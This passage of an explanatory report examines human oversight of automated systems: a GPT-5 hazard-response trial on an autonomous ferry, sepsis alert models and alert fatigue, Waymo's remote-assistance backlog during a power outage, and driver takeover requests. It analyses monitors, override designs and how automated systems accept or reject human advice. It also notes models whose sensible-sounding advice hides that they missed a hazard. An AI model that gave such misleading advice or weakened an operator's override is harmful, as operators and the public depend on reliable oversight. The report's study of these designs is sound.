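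The first test scored the models' descriptions. GPT-5 had the best score, 0.866 out of 1, which it reached in 30 seconds at medium reasoning effort and in 59 seconds at high effort. GPT-4.1 scored 0.830 in under 6 seconds, so most of the extra time improved the score very little. GPT-5 also graded the answers by comparing each one with a description written by a person. The names of the models were hidden during grading, but GPT-5 could still have favored text that resembled its own.

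In the second test, at least 11 people marked the paths they considered acceptable in each scene. A path counted as acceptable if 60% of them agreed. GPT-5 at low effort did best, using a majority vote over three attempts. The table compares it with two rules that ignore what the scene means.

| Hazard | Description score | Acceptable choice, GPT-5 | Always hold position | Always take the rightmost path |
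|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.972 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Warning sign | 0.975 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Person overboard | 0.920 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Diver's flag | 0.512 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 0.845 | 27 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Overall the model beat both rules, but with only 40 scenes the lead is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 52% to 80%, and the one for always going right runs from 35% to 65%. Choosing the best of 21 settings on the same scenes that measured them also flatters the winner. And for people in the water, which is where a mistake could kill someone, going right every time did slightly better than the model. (It was seldom anyone's favorite, though. The raters' preferred paths included it in only 1 of those 20 scenes, compared with 6 for the model.)

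Describing a hazard was easier than steering around it. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the best descriptions, but for each of the four hazards its choices scored the same as always holding position. Presumably it chose to hold position nearly every time. Doing so is safe near a warning sign, but the raters accepted it in only one of the ten scenes with a diver's flag.

Models whose weak descriptions missed the hazard sometimes still gave sensible advice, such as slowing down and keeping clear. An operator who reads that advice could reasonably assume that the system has identified the danger, which should worry anyone who designs an operator's screen.

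The researchers also simulated the boat's movement in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the model's choices had taken it 3.5 meters farther from the fire on average, whereas keeping straight on brought it 4.3 meters closer. The model's results ranged from 0.9 meters closer to 19.5 meters farther away. In the first ten seconds, its choices moved the boat an average of 0.3 meters toward the fire, so holding position would have been better over that period.

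### On the water

In the sea trial, a 5-meter ferry prototype made five runs past a diver's flag. The researchers raised the alert by hand, so the trial didn't test the monitor. They used GPT-5 at medium effort, which was one of the best at recognizing the flag and took about 30 seconds to answer. In the run they describe in detail, it identified the flag and the likely presence of divers, and chose a path along the middle of the channel, to the left of the buoy. The operator then took over with a joystick and docked the boat. The trial showed that the parts work together on a real boat. It also showed that 30 seconds is a long wait, since the ferry would cover about 31 meters in that time at its normal 2 knots.

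How useful the maneuver is depends on how fast the operator responds. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels in which taking control took more than 20 seconds even in simple situations, and a survey of merchant shipping that suggests several minutes. If an operator needs 20 seconds, a model that takes 30 seconds to decide finishes too late to help, while one that takes 6 can act for most of the wait. If the operator needs three minutes, either model is fast enough, but a decision based on a single picture may be out of date long before the operator takes over.

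### What the international code asks for

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has spent almost a decade on a safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code. Christensen and colleagues designed their system around the 2024 draft. Under that draft, a ship that goes beyond its operating limits should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its crew and the operator. Its navigation system must be "capable of being overridden at all times" and must "allow for control to be taken immediately". Any change to the voyage plan needs human approval, so the ferry's fallback is a short detour that does not change the plan.

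The ferry meets the notification requirement only if its monitor raises the alert. Under the draft, systems should also detect when they have left their operational design domain, the conditions they were designed for. An unfamiliar image does not reliably show that this has happened. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe, where a Chinese road sign is outside the car's domain but a rare European sign is inside it, even if the training data barely covers it. A monitor that measures familiarity could flag both signs. It could also fail to raise an alert when a ship sails beyond its permitted area into water that looks the same.

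The override works at all times, but whether it is immediate depends on the definition. The ferry blends the two commands:

$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{auto}} + (0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{human}}$$

When the operator first moves the joystick, α is 0, so the automatic command counts in full and the operator's counts for half. If the operator keeps pushing, α rises steadily to 1, when only the joystick counts. If the operator pushes against the automatic system with equal force, the two commands cancel out when 1 − α equals 0.5 + 0.5α, which is when α reaches one third. Until then, the boat keeps following the automatic command unless the operator pushes harder. The blend makes the handover smooth and lets the automatic system resume if the radio link fails, but a regulator would still want to know how long α takes to reach one third.

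The IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and its wording may differ from the draft that Christensen and colleagues quote. Baird Maritime's *IMO finalises new safety code for autonomous ships* lists alert management and remote operations among the chapters of the last draft. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), the master always keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when not on board. The code took effect on July 1, 2026, but countries don't have to apply it yet. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives January 1, 2032 as the planned date for a mandatory version. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* explains that the code covers large cargo ships that trade internationally, so a five-meter ferry would be exempt anyway.

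### Five operators

Christensen and colleagues also used the five runs at sea to study what operators need between the alert and the override. Each run had a different participant, chosen internally, and the same diver's flag. Two of the participants had driven a boat before, but none had steered one remotely. A study this small can reveal problems with a design, but it can't show how common they are.

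Each participant played a captain in charge of ten ferries, although only one ferry was running. Participants practiced with the joystick and knew they would have to deal with an anomaly, but not what it would be. They sat next to the control station until the model had made its choice and the boat had begun to move, and then the researchers brought them to the controls. The study therefore did not test whether a busy operator would notice the alert, or how long one would take to respond.

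All five worked out what the anomaly was, at least to some extent, and docked the boat safely. All five also said the system was better than no guidance, although none had faced an anomaly without it.

Their complaints were about the display. The alert and the model's explanation were on one screen and the map was on another, so people who watched either the camera or the map missed what the other showed. Several found the explanation too long to read while steering, and some ignored it. They wanted the hazard and the boat's path drawn on the camera view. Many were unsure when the system had first detected the anomaly, even though the screen showed the time since detection.

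The most serious problem was that several participants couldn't tell whether the boat was already steering itself away from the flag or only suggesting that they steer it away.

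## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

The five people who tried the ferry's controls each handled a single alert that they knew was coming. Nurses and doctors get alerts throughout a shift, usually while they are busy with something else. Some of the best-studied alerts are for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports 1.7 million adult hospitalizations for sepsis a year in the United States and links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

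Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Version 1 used the same type of formula as the parcel sorter, but with many measurements instead of only thickness. When a score reaches the hospital's threshold, the staff get an alert. The score estimates how likely the patient is to develop sepsis, but doesn't show whether the model has learned from similar patients.

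### The first version in Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested version 1 on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covers 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019 and uses an alert threshold of 6. The following table is based on the paper's counts.

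| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but only 33% of those with sepsis (its sensitivity). It correctly raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis. It scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

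Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. Other outside tests ranged from 47% to 83% on the coin-toss measure, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

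An alert is most useful when the doctor hasn't already noticed the problem. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts in Michigan were for patients who did not get antibiotics in time, and those 183 were about one in 38 of all the patients flagged. This may be partly because version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected an infection could raise the score by treating it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, cites an 87% success rate for the model, which fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

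### Why most of the alerts were false

A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, but it applies to a very large group. Out of 1,000 hospitalizations in Michigan, about 66 involved sepsis and 934 did not. The model caught a third of the 66, which is 22. It also flagged 17% of the 934, which is about 160. So there were 182 alerts, of which 22 were correct. In general, if *r* is the share of patients with the condition, the share of alerts that are correct is

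$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times r}{\text{sensitivity} \times r + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - r)}$$

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Per 1,000 hospitalizations | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured in Michigan | 22 | 160 | 12% |
| Model catches every case | 66 | 160 | 29% |
| Half as many false alarms | 22 | 80 | 22% |
| Half as much sepsis | 11 | 165 | 6% |

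Even if a model caught every case of sepsis, seven in ten of its alerts would be false. If sepsis became half as common, an alert would be about half as likely to be correct.

### The current version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For comparison, they set the threshold in each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

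| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Share of alerts correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 35 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. When version 1 caught the same share of cases, 60%, only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The Michigan row shows how much the share of correct alerts depends on how common sepsis is. The model caught nearly twice the share of cases as in the 2021 study, at the same specificity, but the share of correct alerts rose only from 12% to 13% because fewer patients counted as having sepsis. The two studies defined sepsis differently. At the 2021 study's rate of sepsis, 20% of alerts would have been correct.

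These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If staff used each score to predict whether a patient would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, they would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make any alert more accurate.

Operators also have to learn the threshold their own hospital system uses. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not at the other three systems, so a nurse who moves from Ann Arbor to Atlanta can't interpret scores the way she used to. According to Epic, more than 100 organizations still used version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

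### Ignoring alerts and trusting silence

Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore alerts, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, measured it in a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate a sepsis patient's alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. A high number of admissions had no significant effect, which suggests that the problem was the alerts themselves and not just a busy day.

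The commentary mentioned above reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023. If the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and staff acknowledged correct and false alerts equally often, they would have acknowledged alerts for about 4% of sepsis cases. Karin Molander, an emergency physician, told Scientific American that doctors were turning off alerts from many older programs without acknowledging them.

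Ignoring an alert isn't always careless. If it takes five minutes to check a patient, then based on the 2021 Michigan figures, a nurse would spend about 40 minutes on checks for each patient with sepsis, which is clearly worth it. But she would spend more than three hours for each patient with sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

Clinicians can also make the mistake of treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is well. In Michigan in 2021, 5.4% of the patients without an alert had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so the absence of an alert was very weak evidence that a patient didn't have sepsis. The model was right about roughly 95% of the patients it didn't flag, but an alarm that never went off would have been right about roughly 93% of all patients.

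The clearest measured example comes from breast screening. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that radiologists who relied too much on detection software became less sensitive to disease. Presumably they looked less carefully at areas that the software had left unmarked. Ignored alerts would not explain the drop, because a radiologist who ignores the software should do about as well as one who doesn't have it. Ignoring alerts therefore mostly wastes the system, but trusting the absence of an alert can leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

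In version 2, the lack of an alert can also mean that the model hasn't assessed the patient yet. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and in Michigan 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour before a result was available. A clinician could easily mistake the lack of an alert for a low score. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help these patients. For others, it would make the lack of an alert a more reliable sign that they don't have sepsis, but it would also cause more false alarms and give clinicians more reason to ignore the next alert.

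### What changed in 2020

Sepsis alerts surged when COVID-19 reached American hospitals. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) aligned the hospitals' records by the week of each one's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
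| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

By the third week after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts. They had canceled elective surgeries, so many of the healthier patients were gone. This explains only part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered alerts, that share would have risen to 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker or had a different disease.

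In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses had reported getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious and blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis before the pandemic, but now many patients had fevers caused by a virus.

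It is less clear whether the alerts were wrong, because Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, which *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found in 28.2% of hospitalizations with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals. Some alerts may therefore have been correct about sepsis but not much help, since hospitals had built their response around bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work on a virus. The alerts also reached many wards at once, when staff had the least time for them.

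The model kept scoring each patient as before and gave no warning that the mix of patients had changed. Nurses noticed the problem instead. A detector for single novel inputs, like the ferry's, might not have helped, because a fever with a fast pulse looks ordinary in any one patient.

A simple count of alerts would have shown the change. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10%. A rule that notified somebody when the share passed 12% would have gone off in the second week after the first case, at least a week before Michigan acted. A good threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, though, and one hospital's figures are noisier than the average of 24 hospitals. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports that more sophisticated tools detected medically relevant shifts in simulations with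 retinal photographs.

Other shifts would be harder to catch. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a routine software update can change how a hospital's records define a measurement, or that a more sensitive blood test can change what a positive result means. Alerts might then go to the wrong patients while the total number hardly changed. The researchers recommend that clinicians report cases where a model's output conflicts with their own judgment, and that hospitals make reporting easy. This requires clinicians to keep forming their own judgments, and some who take the absence of an alert as reassurance may not.

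### A system that clinicians answered

The Johns Hopkins system, TREWS, had a much better reception. Henry, Adams and colleagues followed it at five hospitals for two years, up to March 2020. The table compares it with version 1 of Epic's model.

| | Epic, version 1 (Michigan) | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits with sepsis | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Visits flagged | 18% | 6.7% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 82% |
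| Specificity | 83% | 95% |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 12% | 25% |

Clinicians evaluated the alert in 89% of the visits that TREWS flagged, and in 73% they did so within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated, or 10,644. When the researchers checked the records afterwards, only 5,388 of those patients met their criteria for sepsis. The criteria may have missed some real cases, and clinicians may have agreed with some false alarms.

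Doctors also failed to confirm 29% of the alerts for patients who did meet the criteria. They were more likely to dismiss a correct alert in the evening or at night, and when the patient was one of the atypical cases for which a doctor most needs a second opinion: patients who were younger, lacked the key symptoms or were severely ill in other ways.

Patients whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than those whose alerts went unanswered or were dismissed, after adjustment for other differences. This comparison is flawed because doctors confirm the obvious cases, which they would treat quickly without any alert. Adjustment can remove only the differences that the researchers measured.

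Adams and colleagues (2022) studied patient outcomes in a companion paper. According to the commentary comparing the two systems, TREWS was associated with fewer deaths from sepsis and shorter organ failure. The commentary calls the study a trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classifies it as a cohort study, which lacks random assignment. The same review describes more convincing evidence of a more modest benefit from a different alert system. In a randomized trial of that system in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care.

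Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses about how they had come to trust the sepsis alert system TREWS. None of them fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly thought that it checked measurements against fixed limits. They didn't see their limited understanding as much of an obstacle. They had learned how the system behaved by watching what it did with different kinds of patients, listening to colleagues and reading about its testing.

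The timing of the alerts also helped. Clinicians wanted to check each alert against the patient in front of them, so the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising one. Waiting gives up some of the early warning that a prediction model is supposed to provide, but a doctor at the bedside can usually see what the alert is about and learns something about the system each time.

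The interviews can't show whether this trust was deserved. The researchers recruited people who had used TREWS for at least six months at one hospital, and anyone who disliked it had less reason to volunteer. Several interviewees worried about colleagues who would let the tool decide and "stop assessing".

### The model, the interface or the study

TREWS's better model explains part of the difference. If TREWS had had Epic's specificity of 83%, only about 9% of its alerts would have been correct at its hospitals, where sepsis was rarer. Fewer false alarms should mean less fatigue, which is consistent with the effect of alert volume on clinicians' responses. TREWS was also used in the health system that developed it. When Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues applied its predecessor at a Dutch hospital, they had problems with the patient group, the measurements and the definition of the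 outcome (*Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, 2022).

Differences between the studies exaggerate the gap. They used different definitions of sepsis, and the TREWS figure of 89% includes any evaluation that a clinician entered, however late, on a page that asked for one, which is different from acknowledging an alert from Epic's model. The TREWS developers also evaluated their own system, and Suchi Saria, a senior author on both the study and the interviews, is affiliated with the company Bayesian Health.

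The interface is the hardest part to judge. The commentary describes the early involvement of nurses and doctors as a major factor. Henry, Adams and colleagues cite laboratory simulations in which interface design affected whether clinicians adopted a tool, but their own hospital study didn't compare two interfaces for the same model. It may be possible to compare two models with the same interface, because the four health systems in the 2026 study changed nothing else about their sepsis alerts when they replaced version 1 with version 2. Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but not how often staff responded. If the health systems have records of responses before and after the switch, those would show how much a better model achieves by itself.

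## Robotaxis that all asked for help at once

A robotaxi that asks a person for help may have to wait in traffic until somebody answers. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. So many of them asked for help at about the same time that Waymo's staff couldn't keep up.

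Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked well enough in smaller outages.

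### What the car asks and what the worker can answer

Waymo described its remote assistance in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated February 17, 2026. The workers don't drive the cars or watch over them. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a free worker certified for that type of question. Some requests are for a simple check of whether the car is empty or clean, and others are for a path around an obstacle. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, told the senator that its workers can see what the car sees and its planned actions.

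The worker's answer is only advice. The car keeps control of the steering and brakes, and it can reject or delay a suggestion. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

A message typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and an American center, and 0.25 seconds if the worker is abroad. About half of the workers are in the Philippines. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the worker needs, and the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Those figures are for February 2026, not the night of the outage.

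Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car that sends a question about a dark traffic light waits until a worker has dealt with it. Other companies described different arrangements to the senator. If nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Zoox can reduce the number of robotaxis available when its workers are too busy.

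### How the backlog formed

The first traffic lights went out around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing that requests for help grew as the outage lasted into the evening and the cars met more dark traffic lights, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By about 5 p.m., requests were well above normal. Waymo had already begun returning cars to their depots at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended its taxi service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

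Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes these as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 cars were there, so some must have stopped more than once. The count also includes ordinary traffic delays, and Waymo hasn't said how many stops were due to unanswered requests for help. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but at least 63 times someone had to come and move it.

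*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

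### A queue in numbers

The numbers in the following example are invented, apart from the 70 workers. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can clear about 2.3 requests a second. Suppose that 3 arrive every second. The backlog grows by 0.67 a second, so after ten minutes 400 cars are waiting. The workers need 171 seconds to get through those 400, which means that a new request waits almost three minutes before anybody looks at it. In general, if λ is the rate of requests, μ is the rate at which workers can clear them, and the overload has lasted for a time *t*, then

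$$\text{wait} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu} - 1\right) t$$

| Requests per second | Cars waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | almost none | almost none |
| 2.5 | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 3.0 | 400 | 2 minutes 51 seconds |
| 3.5 | 700 | 5 minutes |

At 2 requests a second, the workers are busy 86% of the time and everything seems fine. Going from 2.5 to 3.5 requests a second increases demand by 40% but makes the wait seven times as long.

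The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests drop from 3 to 2 a second after ten minutes, the workers reduce the backlog by only one request every three seconds and need another 20 minutes to clear it. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, although cars returning to the depots also had to cross intersections where the traffic lights were out.

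These rates are too high for the real event. Three requests a second would be 10,800 an hour, and the cars crossed only about 7,000 dark lights all day. But the wait depends on the ratio of requests to capacity, so fewer requests can cause the same wait if fewer workers are free. With 7 workers and 0.3 requests a second, 40 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and a new request would still wait almost three minutes. So either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds or only a small part of the staff was free to give them. The second explanation is plausible, because the workers serve several cities and can take only the types of request they are certified to handle.

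In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offers another explanation, which he calls speculation. If a company sorts and assigns requests poorly, delays can escalate beyond what a shortage of workers would cause.

Outsiders can't check any of this without knowing how often the cars request help and how long workers take to respond. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often workers help their vehicles. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the figure three weeks later.

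### Many questions with one cause

A shared pool of workers is efficient when cars run into trouble for unrelated reasons. If 800 cars each have a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, they make 8 requests a minute on average. Ten workers who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 20 a minute, and demand would exceed that in roughly one minute out of 10,000, or about once a week. If a power cut raises each car's chance of asking to 5%, the average rises to 40 requests a minute. That is twice as many as the workers can handle, so the wait grows by a minute every minute until the power returns or someone takes the cars off the road.

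Each of those requests can be sensible on its own. Under Chow's rule, if an error is 100 times as bad as a question, a car should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure. But a question does more harm when it leaves the car blocking an intersection for several minutes. If an error is only 10 times as bad as that question, the threshold falls to 90%, and a car that is 95% sure should go ahead. A car that doesn't account for the length of the queue will keep using the 99% threshold.

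It will also slow down other cars. In the example with 70 workers, one extra request at the start of the overload takes up 30 seconds of one worker's time, which delays every later request by 0.43 seconds. About 4,200 more requests arrive before the queue clears, so the extra request adds half an hour to the other cars' total waiting time.

Stopped cars can also block each other. Smith noticed this in pictures from the outage and points out that workers may have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

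During the power cut, city emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, just when Waymo needed firefighters and police to move some of its cars. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophes.

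More workers wouldn't help if an earthquake also took down the mobile networks. According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses contact with its workers can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That might block less traffic than in December, when cars that could still reach the workers waited at intersections for an answer.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A prompt answer can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as the law requires, and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. These details come from NTSB's *Automated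 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car had already done the right thing, and asking for help made the outcome worse. KnowNo's guaranteed success rate for household robots depends on people answering correctly, and here a worker didn't. One case can't show how often workers make such mistakes. A slow connection probably didn't cause this one, because the delay is a fraction of a second and the bus was standing still.

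All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The case also shows that some advice is harder to reject. If a car detects a cyclist on the path a worker suggests, it has a clear reason to refuse. It has much less reason to reject an answer it requested because it was uncertain. To do so, it would have to weigh the worker's "No" against its own evidence of flashing lights, and perhaps ask a second worker if the two conflicted.

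Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software after similar incidents with school buses. In November 2026, the road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

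### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo's main remedy for the backlog is to reduce how often its cars request help. It can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to the cars there. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark lights.

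Both changes make sense. A single light that looks dark could be broken, or the car could have a poor view of it. If the whole neighborhood has no power, the light is almost certainly off, so a worker's confirmation adds little. The internal alert could have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend service. Like a count of sepsis alerts, it can reveal a change that no single request would show.

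A car that knows the power is out still has to judge whether each intersection is safe to enter. On December 20, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections. A worker who looks at the scene might notice an officer whose signal the car has missed. Without that check, a misjudgment becomes a silent failure. If cars misjudged one dark intersection in 1,000 (an invented rate), 7,000 crossings would include about seven errors. The cars would also tend to make the same mistakes, since they share software and information about the outage.

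Hand signals are a known weakness of Waymo's cars. In November 2026, Waymo announced a recall over intersections where people direct traffic, after a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* dates the crash to May 8 and reports that the recall seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo had finished updating their software by November 6. The reports don't link the crash to a power cut, but Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that officers sometimes direct traffic by hand during outages. A safer version of the remedy might let a car skip the question about the light but still ask for help when it detects a person directing traffic.

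The remedy also deals with only one cause. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo temporarily stopped its service that November because several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A blackout map doesn't help during a flood, and the alert Waymo described to the California regulator counts only requests about traffic lights.

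## Cars that hand control back to the driver

Automated systems in private cars hand the driving back to the person behind the wheel, who may have only seconds to respond. A Waymo car instead keeps control of the steering while it waits for a remote worker's advice.

Under the levels defined by the standards body SAE, a Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it throughout and step in whenever it gets something wrong, with or without an alert. Tesla's Autopilot is an example. A Level 3 system, also known as conditional automation, drives alone under certain conditions, such as on a motorway, while the driver does something else. When it reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control within a limited time. Befelein, who studies these handovers, calls them a critical bottleneck for safety.

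The absence of an alert means different things in Level 2 and Level 3 cars. A Level 3 driver can keep watching a film as long as there is no alert, but a Level 2 driver who does so is misusing the system, even after many hours without trouble.

### Ten seconds on a motorway

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, it travels 361 meters in ten seconds.

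Suppose that roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The times in this example are invented, but the order of events is realistic.

| Time after the alert | What the driver does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hears the alert while watching a film | 0 m |
| 1 s | Looks up at the road | 36 m |
| 2 s | Grips the wheel | 72 m |
| 3 s | Touches the brake | 108 m |
| 7 s | Knows which lane is closed and whether the next one is free | 253 m |
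| 8 s | Changes lanes | 289 m |

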